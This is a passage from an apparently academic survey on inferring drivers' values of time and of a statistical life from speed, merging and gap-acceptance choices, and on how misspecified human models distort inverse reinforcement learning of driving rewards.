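The left side is the expected loss from death per hour of driving. In the example it equals a quarter of the value of an hour, or €3.75. (This formula gives a VSL of €7.5 million because it uses an infinitesimal change in speed instead of a full 1 km/h.) If engineers halve the risk of death at every speed, the driver goes 15% faster, so the risk per hour returns to its old level and the risk per kilometre falls by only 13%.

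This driver behaves as Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts, without aiming for any level of risk. But *Considerations on speed selection and risk homeostasis in driving* shows that a driver who maximises utility behaves this way only under very restrictive conditions. In the example, the driver's behaviour no longer matches the prediction exactly once fuel costs are added. More generally, drivers may offset part of the safety gain.

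### What drivers do when fuel gets dearer

The speed-choice condition contains two unknown prices, w and V, and one observed speed cannot determine both, so researchers must take one from another source.

Wolff (2014), in *Value of time*, estimated w from drivers' choices. The data are hourly average speeds in both directions at four places on rural highways in Washington State from 2005 to 2008. The speed limit was 70 mph (113 km/h), and a vehicle passed in each lane only about every 30 seconds, so drivers could mostly choose their own speed. Wolff left out hours with rain, frost or poor visibility and concentrated on weekdays between 4 and 6 p.m.

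When fuel prices rose by $1 a gallon, average speed fell by 0.27 mph. Earlier work in Los Angeles had found no such effect on uncongested roads at night. Wolff attributes that kind of result partly to the seasons, because fuel prices and speeds both tend to be higher in summer.

Wolff estimates the value of time from a 70.82-mile drive after the price of gasoline has risen from $3 to $4. Driving more slowly adds 14 seconds to the trip and saves 4.6 cents of fuel. With an average of 1.2 people in the car, this implies a value of time of $10.02 per person per hour. Including the lower risk of crashes and fines raises the estimate to $12.70. The estimates range from 45% to 63% of the average wage.

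The measured response of 0.27 mph hardly affects this estimate. If drivers had slowed twice as much, both the fuel they saved and the time they lost would have roughly doubled, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. The $10.02 comes almost entirely from applying the speed-choice condition at $4 a gallon. At $2.91, the average price in the data, the same calculation gives about $7.30.

Drivers' response to fuel prices is more useful as a test of the model. If time and fuel were the only costs, and each extra mph burned the same amount of extra fuel, the best speed would be proportional to 1/√P, where P is the fuel price. A rise from $3 to $4 would then slow drivers by about 9.5 mph, 35 times as much as Wolff observed. The predicted slowdown would be smaller if fuel use rose more steeply at higher speeds, but drivers may also have stayed near 70 mph out of habit or to avoid a fine.

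If a driver stays exactly at the speed limit, we can infer only a range for their value of time. The time saved by the last 1 mph below the limit must be worth the added fuel and risk, while the time saved by going 1 mph over must be worth less than the added fuel, risk and expected fine.

Engineers have also tried to estimate how drivers perceive the costs. *Fundamental Researches on a Desired Speed Selection Model Based on Perceived Cost* (Matsuo and Hirobata, 2013) reviews a 2009 study in which Tarko modelled cars and trucks on four-lane roads in Indiana. The study takes the speeds of vehicles with no car close ahead as the speeds their drivers want, and assumes that drivers minimise a perceived cost made up of time, risk and the threat of enforcement. Comparing roads can show which features make drivers slow down, but speeds alone cannot separate V from the perceived risk, because the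 model always multiplies the two.

### What states and drivers did when limits rose

In 1987 the US Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) used the states' decisions to estimate this value, V. They found that the higher limit raised speeds by about 3.5% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In 21 states with complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. A state that accepted this exchange must have valued a statistical life at no more than that amount.

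Drivers slow down where they see danger, which can hide the effect of speed on deaths. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) found almost no correlation between speeds and deaths in the raw data. They then used the new speed limit to isolate changes in speed that were not responses to danger, with urban interstates and other rural highways for comparison. They estimated that a cut of about 1% in travel time went with a 10% increase in deaths.

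Separate estimates for the 21 states ranged from −$1.12 million to $9.71 million, but sampling error could explain differences this large. The weighted average was $1.14 million. If journals had published only the three statistically significant results, that average would have been $2.31 million.

These figures measure governments' choices, and they describe drivers only if legislators knew the trade-off and voted as a typical driver would have wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find this plausible, because a widely distributed report had set out the evidence in 1984 and no state later reversed its decision. The bound also depends on their assumption that an hour is worth the full wage. At half the wage, which is close to Wolff's estimate, the bound falls to $0.77 million.

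If a 3.5% increase in speed causes 35% more deaths, risk rises with roughly the ninth power of speed. Using a ninth power instead of a fourth in the worked case cuts the implied VSL from €7.3 million to €3.2 million. But a new speed limit may also change how much speeds differ between cars, so this exponent need not apply to one driver who speeds up alone.

van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, separates a driver's own costs from those that fall on others. The study compares highways in California, Oregon and Washington whose limits rose in 1987 or 1996 with similar highways whose limits did not. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal accidents by 34% to 60%. For crashes between vehicles, van Benthem assigns each driver an equal share of the cost.

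With time valued at the after-tax wage, a driver benefits from going faster if their value of a statistical life (VSL) is below $6.0 million in 2006 dollars. The threshold for society is lower, at $0.9 million to $2.0 million, because faster traffic also injures other people and pollutes the air. The $0.9 million figure includes the effects of pollution on adults' health, which are particularly uncertain.

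The $6.0 million figure is a break-even point for drivers, calculated from the consequences of a government decision. It is not an estimate of drivers' preferences, because the study does not track which individuals sped up. The figure falls to $2.36 million with the lower values of time that the US Department of Transportation recommends.

The value of life implied by a driver's speed depends as much on whose deaths the driver counts as on how many the driver expects. Suppose half of the 5 deaths per billion kilometres in the worked case are people outside the car, and the driver ignores them. The implied value of the driver's own statistical life is then €14.6 million. The result is the same for a driver who counts everyone but underestimates the risk by half, so speed alone cannot show whether a driver is selfish or mistaken about the risk.

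### How much risk does a shorter gap buy?

A driver waiting to turn across traffic can also trade safety for time by accepting a shorter gap. The critical gap is the shortest one the driver would accept. Researchers cannot observe it directly, but they can bound it. If a consistent driver refuses gaps of three and five seconds and then accepts one of seven, the driver's critical gap is between five and seven seconds. If F(t) is the share of drivers with a critical gap below t seconds, the probability of this record is F(7) − F(5). The analyst can then choose the F that makes all the drivers' records most probable. Counting every refusal as a separate driver would make the population look too cautious, because cautious drivers refuse more gaps before they accept one.

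To find the price of risk, we need to know how much waiting a shorter critical gap saves. If oncoming cars pass at random at a rate of q per second, a driver who needs a gap of G seconds waits on average

W(G) = (e^(qG) − qG − 1)/q

At 720 cars an hour, q is 0.2 per second. The average wait is 5.6 seconds for a critical gap of six seconds and 3.6 seconds for one of five, so the shorter critical gap saves two seconds per turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it also raises the chance of a conflict, in which an oncoming driver has to brake hard, from 2 to 5 in 10,000. The turning driver then saves about 6,700 seconds, or 1.9 hours, for each additional conflict. If the driver values time at €15 an hour and is indifferent between the two critical gaps, avoiding a conflict is worth about €28 to them.

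Converting €28 per conflict into a value of a statistical life (VSL) requires the number of deaths per conflict. If one conflict in 250,000 is fatal and we ignore all other harm, the VSL is €7 million. If one in 25,000 is fatal, it is €0.7 million. Deaths at any one junction are so rare that this conversion could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is safer to report the seconds saved per conflict.

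Shortening the critical gap saves more time in heavier traffic. At 1,080 cars an hour, cutting the gap from six seconds to five saves 4.2 seconds, compared with two seconds in lighter traffic. A driver who trades time against risk should therefore accept shorter gaps in heavier traffic, while one with a fixed risk limit should not.

A driver cannot recover time already spent waiting, and in random traffic a long wait does not make a long gap any more likely. A driver who accepts shorter gaps after a long wait may be running late, feel pressure from the queue behind, or have learned that the traffic is heavier than it looked. Data pooled across drivers can hide this shift to shorter gaps because the most cautious drivers tend to wait longest and then accept long gaps.

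Bontje and Zgonnikov fitted a trade-off between two measures of how close the oncoming car is, so their gap experiments do not show how much drivers value their time. To measure what a second of waiting is worth to drivers, an experimenter would have to vary how long they expect to wait for the next gap.

### Misjudged savings, habit and the pleasure of speed

All these calculations assume that drivers know how much time they save by going faster. Over one kilometre, speeding up from 30 to 40 km/h saves 30 seconds, whereas speeding up from 100 to 110 km/h saves only 3.3. People tend to underestimate savings at low speeds and overestimate them at high speeds, an error that psychologists call the time-saving bias. Other errors and motives also distort what an analyst infers from motorway speeds:

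| The driver | Inferred value of time, if fuel is the main cost of speed | Inferred VSL, if death is the main cost of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks going faster saves twice as much time as it does | Twice the true value | Half the true value |
| Perceives half the true risk | Slightly too high | Half the true value |
| Enjoys the extra speed half as much as the time it saves | 1.5 times the true value | Two thirds of the true value |

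Tscharaktschiew (2016), in *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior from time saving*, calculates that the time-saving bias costs a representative German driver at most 1.2 euro cents per kilometre. This low cost is not enough to defend the economic method, because total cost changes little near the best speed, so a mistake that costs the driver little can still cause a large error in the inferred weights.

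Suppose the driver in the worked case has a VSL of €7.5 million but thinks going faster saves twice as much time as it does. If the driver weighs only time and the risk of death, they travel at 115 km/h instead of 100 and lose only 0.8 cents per kilometre. An analyst who assumes the driver judges the time saving correctly would infer a VSL of €3.75 million.

The time-saving bias also affects the case for speed limits. *Why are highway speed limits really justified?* (Tscharaktschiew, 2020) models German motorway drivers who pay fuel tax and impose costs on others. If drivers judge time savings correctly, the tax largely offsets those costs, and harm to others does not justify a speed limit for most drivers. If they have the bias, the tax is not enough. These results are calculated from assumed preferences, not from preferences estimated from drivers' choices.

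Another defence is that people can settle on a good speed through experience, without doing the arithmetic. Wolff accepts that few drivers could calculate the best speed and suggests that expensive fuel makes them more attentive to how much they burn. A commuter can plausibly learn from experience how long the journey takes, but cannot learn the risk of death this way, because at 5 deaths per billion kilometres, someone driving 15,000 kilometres a year would encounter one such death in about 13,000 years.

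Drivers' beliefs about such small risks could be wrong by far more than a factor of two. If drivers applied the probability-weighting curve with γ = 0.674 to the risk of each kilometre, the implied VSL in the worked case would fall from €7.3 million to about €21,500. That figure is hard to believe, and it would change if drivers judged the risk per journey instead.

Habit and social norms cause a different problem. Suppose someone always drives at 100 km/h or matches the surrounding traffic. If a new crash barrier halves the risk of death at every speed and the driver does not speed up, the implied VSL doubles although the driver's preferences have not changed. The nearly empty roads in Wolff's study reduce the pressure to match other cars but do not remove habit. The habit may have begun as a sensible compromise, in which case the usual speed still contains information about preferences.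 Even then, a small response to a new fuel price or a safer road may show only that habits change slowly.

Some people also like going fast, or at least dislike going slowly. Filipi, Karlínová and Krčál (2022), in *The disutility of driving below the speed limit on highways*, analysed 159 responses to an online survey in the Czech Republic. One group considered driving at 110 km/h instead of 130, and another considered a detour that caused the same delay. For a 15-minute delay on a long trip, people wanted an average of 93 Czech crowns to drive slowly and 61 to take the detour. For a daily commute, they wanted about 95% more to drive slowly than to take the detour.

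The time-saving bias cannot easily explain this difference, because the survey stated the journey times. Safety cannot easily explain it either, since driving more slowly should reduce the risk while a detour adds distance. When asked what would bother them, 38% of respondents said they did not like driving that slowly, and 26% mentioned having to get out of the way of faster cars, a problem that would largely disappear if everyone slowed down. The choices were hypothetical, and about half of the respondents were under 27.

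If the ratio for the long trip applied to Wolff's drivers, only about $6.60 of the $10.02 would be the value of time itself. The $10.02 would then overstate what these drivers would pay to save an hour by taking a shorter route at the same speed. An analyst who only wants to predict motorway speeds can still leave the two motives combined.

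## How do the recovered weights change with the assumption?

The value of a statistical life that an analyst infers from a driver's speed depends on whether the driver judges the risk correctly. The weights inferred from a merge also depend on this, and a single merging decision can illustrate by how much.

Suppose a driver enters a gap half of the time when merging saves five seconds and carries a 5% chance of forced hard braking. (These numbers, and all those calculated from them, are illustrative and do not come from real drivers.) Under the softmax rule, someone who enters half of the time values entering and waiting equally, so the time saved must be worth as much as the risk. The cost B of one forced braking, in seconds, is then

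B = s / (λπ)

Here s is the number of saved seconds that the driver counts, π is the weight the driver gives to the chance of braking, and λ is loss aversion. Each assumption fills in this formula differently:

| Assumption | Seconds counted | Weight on the risk | Cost of one forced braking | Risk an unbiased planner with this cost would accept to save 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, full foresight | 5 | 5% | 100 s | 5% |
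| Probability weighting, γ = 0.67 | 5 | 11.6% | 43 s | 11.6% |
| The same, with λ = 2.25 | 5 | 11.6% | 19 s | 26% |
| Average over the worst fifth of cases | 5 | 25% | 20 s | 25% |
| Short planning horizon | 2 | 5% | 40 s | 12.5% |
| Reaction delay, driver saw a 3% risk | 5 | 3% | 167 s | 3% |

When one driver has several biases, their effects multiply. A driver with short foresight, probability weighting and loss aversion would put the cost at 7.6 seconds, so the same behaviour is compatible with costs that differ by a factor of 22. Biases can also offset each other. A delayed driver who saw a 3% risk and overweighted it would put the cost at 58 seconds. The two rows with probability weighting treat the time and the braking as separate outcomes. If the driver judges their sum instead, the costs in those rows change from 43 and 19 seconds to 41 and 21 seconds.

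β does not appear in the formula because the two options have equal value, and β times zero is zero. At other acceptance rates it matters. If the driver entered 73% of the time, the cost would be 80 seconds with a β of 1 per second and 60 seconds with a β of 0.5. A second merge with a different time saving would let the analyst estimate β and the cost together.

If we assume the driver has a personal risk limit near 5%, they might enter half of the time whether merging saved five seconds or fifty, so we can't infer the cost from the observation. In an evidence accumulation model, a driver who starts halfway to the boundary for entering enters half of the time only if the evidence is, on average, against entering. If the boundary and the noise are both 1 and each second of net advantage adds 0.2 to the drift, the cost is 161 seconds.

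The last column of the table matters to anyone who reuses the weights. An automated car that maximises expected reward with the 19-second penalty for hard braking would accept a 26% chance of hard braking to save five seconds, five times the risk at which the human hesitated. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tests reward functions with a similar calculation. It finds the probability of success at which a gamble between a good and a bad trajectory is worth as much as a guaranteed trajectory of intermediate value, such as not driving, and converts this probability to kilometres per collision. Designers can compare that figure with the risk people tolerate.

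### Which weights absorb the error?

A wrong assumption affects the weights on safety, comfort and progress in different ways. In the table below, the analyst assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver with full foresight, no delay and correct beliefs. The analyst also fixes β at 1 and has data from varied situations. The direction of a change is "derived" if it follows from the formulas, "simulated" if researchers found it with artificial agents, and "observed" if they found it by fitting both models to the same people.

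| What the analyst's model leaves out | Safety weight | Comfort weight | Progress weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra noise | Too low | Too low | Too low, by the same factor | Derived |
| Overweighting of small risks | Too high | Little change | Little change | Derived |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high if discomfort is a loss | Little change | Derived |
| Short planning horizon | Too low if the danger lies beyond it | Little change | Too low | Derived |
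| Reaction delay | Too low if the danger is growing | Too low | Either way | Derived |
| A limit on risk | Rises with the time at stake | No clear direction | No clear direction | Derived |
| A car the driver overlooked | Too low | Little change | Little change | Derived |
| Distorted beliefs about the car ahead | Either way | Either way | Used as the baseline | Observed |
| Reasoning beyond level 1 | Higher in recorded merges | Little change | Too high in the ramp game, lower in recorded merges | Derived and observed |
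| Options the driver missed | Can change sign | Can change sign | Can change sign | Simulated |

A short horizon makes the progress weight too low, so safety looks too important by comparison, as in the merge above. A delay can push the progress weight either way. It raises the weight when the driver brakes late for a hazard, because that looks like a preference for speed, and lowers it when the driver enters a gap late, because that looks like indifference to time.

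The observed entries can show only that the weights change, because nobody knows a real driver's true weights. There are few such entries because few studies fit two rationality assumptions to the same drivers and publish both sets of weights. The car-following experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest, and its results contradict the simple rule. Participant 2 seemed to overestimate the chance that the car ahead would brake, so the risk-neutral model should have given the higher relative safety weight, but it gave the lower one. For participant 5, who seemed to underestimate that chance, the expected and actual results were both reversed. The rule changes one weight and holds the others fixed, but in a real fit weight can shift between overlapping features, and this experiment had six of them and only a minute of training data per person.

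Sarkar and colleagues estimated weights for the same traffic under different models of reasoning. In their right-turn example, where the driver expects the oncoming car to speed up, waiting requires a safety weight of at least 0.39. Suppose a second driver compares only the best case of each action, and that turning would score 1 for progress and an invented 0.2 for safety if the oncoming car slowed down. Waiting then requires a safety weight of at least 0.75. Although both drivers wait, the second looks much more cautious, because the best case of turning is more tempting than the case the first driver expects.

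Other researchers could have made this comparison but did not. In their roundabout study, Sun and colleagues assumed that the feature weights stay the same whatever the driver decides, and did not re-estimate them under prospect theory.

### Can a wrong assumption be worse than no inference?

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the reward and so knows the right answer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) created biased agents by taking the equation that a perfect planner uses to value its options and changing one part at a time. Some agents discounted the future too heavily or stopped planning after a few steps. Others were too optimistic, exaggerated their control over chance events, or gave losses more weight than gains.

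The researchers scored each inference by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the analyst finally gives to the true reward. In small, randomly generated decision problems, treating a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational could give a worse score than ignoring its behaviour. This happens when the analyst becomes confident in the wrong reward. With four equally likely rewards, an analyst who ignores the behaviour has a log loss of 1.39, while one who cuts the probability of the true reward to 5% has a log loss of 3.0.

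In one of their grid worlds, an agent that plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because it cannot foresee the one further away. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the distant reward is not much better than the near one.

Knowing only the type of bias was often enough to do much better than the Boltzmann assumption. For example, an analyst who knew that an agent was short-sighted, but not by how much, could usually beat it. Even modelling a strict cut-off as gradual discounting, or the reverse, beat it. This is encouraging for driving, where researchers have better evidence that foresight is limited than of exactly how far ahead drivers plan.

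Chan and colleagues also simulated a car merging between two slower cars. Here the analyst knew the planning horizon exactly:

| Planning horizon | Typical probability given to the true reward | Cosine similarity of recovered and true weights | Reward earned by using the recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

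The first column of results shows the reported log losses converted into probabilities. The analyst had four candidate rewards, so guessing would give 25%. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. In the last column, 1 is the reward of the best trajectory and 0 is the reward of driving straight ahead at constant speed.

The reward was easier to recover when the car planned fewer steps ahead. When it planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way whatever its weight on speed. When it planned three or five, a high weight on speed made it leave the road to overtake the car ahead, so an observer could infer the weight from its behaviour. Real drivers seldom provide such clear evidence. Each simulation step also lasts only a tenth of a second, so the longest planning horizon appears to be 0.7 seconds, far shorter than in most driver models.

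Chan and colleagues started the fitting at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck on a poor solution. An analyst who started elsewhere might therefore not recover weights with a similarity score of 0.999. In the case that scored 0.350, the fitting moved away from the true weights, though the resulting weights still earned 86% of the best reward in the same scene.

In the driving task, too, a wrong Boltzmann assumption did far more harm than the differences between correctly modelled horizons.

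### How accurate does the driver model have to be?

No model of drivers is exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the recovered weights. The paper measures model error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a person's actions and their probability under the model. For any set of recorded continuous actions and any tolerance above zero, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong.

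The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording. It would require, for example, a driver with a special liking for accelerations between 1.2000 and 1.2001 m/s², and only if their reward had certain weights. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition that rules it out, they prove that

average ‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

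where w is the true set of weights, ŵ the inferred set and D the divergence. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the weights change. The bound is linear in the squared error, so guaranteeing half the error in the weights takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The condition is hard to meet because it must hold in every situation separately. A merge with two options and two unknown weights fails it, because the value of a second and the penalty for braking can rise together in a proportion that leaves the probability of entering unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Varied merges could still determine both weights, but this theorem would not guarantee it.

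Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. For a driver with three actions, a reward of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.90, the bound is 60 if the analyst assumes 0.95. By comparison, a model that gave every action the driver might take a probability of at least one in a million would have a divergence of at most 14.

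Their experiments are more reassuring. In grid worlds and a video game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error usually shrank as the model of the human improved. Ten people also played the game, and they often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then blended it in increasing amounts with a near-optimal player to get better models, and the inferred reward improved as the models did. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, so the experiment did not test whether trade-offs between goals are inferred correctly. The better models were also built to contain more of the program that imitated the players.

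*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves theorems about which errors do no harm, which depends on what the analyst needs the reward for. If the reward only has to lead to the same best behaviour in the same environment, the Boltzmann assumption is safe as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. A driver who usually refuses a good gap because they overweight a 5% risk does not meet even this condition.

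If the reward must also rank every possible policy correctly, as trade-offs between weights require, the Boltzmann assumption is robust only to a wrong β. β must also be the same in every situation, so this result does not cover a driver who becomes more consistent near the crossing point. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar result for the version of the model in which drivers allow for noise in their later choices.

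These results require perfect agreement and allow the reward to be any function, whereas driver models use a short list of features. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace perfect agreement with a tolerance and derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the reward error exceeds a chosen limit.

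Even a correct model leaves some ambiguity about the reward when the reward can be any function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an analyst who knows a person's policy perfectly and knows whether the person acts optimally or with one of two standard kinds of noise. In each case many rewards still fit, and these rewards can imply different behaviour in a new environment.

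The analyst can pick one of these rewards with no assurance that it is right, prepare for the worst of them, or average over them. Lazzati and Metelli prefer an average, but they point out that treating every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely favors some policies, because some are optimal for many more of those rewards than others. They therefore choose the range of rewards so that no policy is favored at the outset.

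### Options the driver never considered

The recovered weights also depend on which options the analyst assumes the driver had. Suppose a ramp driver can enter now, which saves four seconds but makes the car behind brake at 3 m/s², or wait and save nothing. There is also a second gap that would save three seconds and make nobody brake, but a van hides it from the driver. The driver enters now. An analyst who counts only the options the driver could see concludes that the driver considers each 1 m/s² of braking forced on others no worse than losing 1⅓ seconds. An analyst who works from overhead video and includes the hidden gap puts the limit at a third of a second, which makes the driver look much less considerate.

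Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested such errors in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one list, and the analyst inferred the reward from that choice while assuming a different list. They measured regret, the reward lost by planning with the inferred weights instead of those inferred from the correct list. For each type of error, they tried 24 combinations of lists and environments.

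The median regret was zero for every type of error, but the averages differed. When the lists overlapped and both contained the best route, the average was about zero. It was 0.23 when the analyst's list contained everything on the person's list plus the best route, which the person's list lacked. When the person's list lacked the best route and had options missing from the analyst's list, the average rose to 2.06, and the worst case reached 24.7.

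In the worst cases, the person had picked the better of two bad routes, and every other route on the analyst's list was better than both. The analyst could explain the choice only by inferring that the person liked lava and long journeys, when the person actually disliked both. Similarly, if every alternative on an analyst's list is gentler and faster than what a driver did, the fitted weights may imply that the driver enjoys braking.

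Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors cancel out, leaving an expected regret of zero, if the person would make the same choice from either list and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. But real drivers' blind spots are not random. When they simulated a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

They suggest erring towards a long list. For driving, an analyst who follows this advice also has to correct for near-identical trajectories.

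### How to separate beliefs from preferences

Before fitting a model to real drivers, an analyst can check whether the method would find the right weights if they were known. In a recovery test, the analyst chooses the weights, simulates drivers under one assumption and fits the results under every assumption on the list, then repeats this for each kind of driver. The table does this for the merge, with a true cost of 100 seconds for each forced braking. The short-sighted driver counts two fifths of the time saved, and the delayed driver sees three fifths of the risk:

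| Simulated driver | Inferred with expected reward | Inferred with probability weighting | Inferred with short horizon | Inferred with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 100 s | 43 s | 40 s | 167 s |
| Probability weighting | 233 s | 100 s | 93 s | 388 s |
| Short horizon | 250 s | 107 s | 100 s | 417 s |
| Delay | 60 s | 26 s | 24 s | 100 s |

Every cell fits the simulated driver's one decision perfectly, so the quality of the fit can't be used to detect a wrong assumption. Probability weighting and a short horizon are almost interchangeable here, and mistaking one for the other causes little error as long as conditions stay the same. Wrongly adding a delay to either one makes the recovered cost about four times too high.

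With a larger dataset, the test should also record which assumption best predicts simulated drivers left out of the fitting. If the true assumption does not reliably predict them best, a real dataset of the same kind and size is unlikely to show which assumption is right. The test also cannot detect a bias that is missing from the list.

The errors in the table arise partly because beliefs and preferences have the same effect on a choice. According to Rawat and Rust, economists often separate them by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An analyst would count how often similar merges end in hard braking and use that share as the driver's belief. This fails for the delayed driver, who believes the risk is 3%.

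Analysts also often assume they know the reward of one action in every state, for instance that waiting scores zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong value can make the other rewards wrong even when the model fits the data perfectly. Waiting on an open stretch of ramp is a minor inconvenience to a driver, but waiting at its end means braking to a stop, so scoring both as zero would distort the recovered value of entering.

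Researchers can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. Servers clearly want to win the game, so where they serve reveals their beliefs about the chances of winning. A driving experiment could imitate this by paying participants a fixed amount for each second saved and deducting a fixed amount each time they brake hard. Their choices would then reveal how they judge the risk, if the money mattered more to them than pride or the thrill of a narrow gap.

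Experimenters can also start from the merge at which a driver is indifferent and change one thing at a time:

- **Double the true risk to 10%.** A driver who weighs probabilities correctly now needs to save 10 seconds to stay indifferent. With γ = 0.67, 7.5 seconds are enough, whatever the driver's loss aversion.
- **Bring the same five seconds forward so that they all fall within a short horizon.** The short-sighted driver now accepts risks of up to 12.5%, while a driver with full foresight and no discounting behaves as before.
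- **Hold the risk steady at 5% for several seconds before the choice.** The delayed driver, who had been responding to a risk of 3%, now sees the true figure and needs to save 8.3 seconds.
- **Ask the driver to bet on whether hard braking will follow.** Someone who bets as if the chance were 12% has a mistaken belief. Someone who bets as if it were 5% but merges as if it were 12% has accurate beliefs and gives the risk extra weight.

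Overhead video contains some of this variation, but it is not randomly assigned. Gaps with a higher risk of hard braking tend to occur in dense traffic, where refusing one means a longer wait for the next. Risky and safe gaps in such recordings therefore differ in the value of entering as well as in risk.
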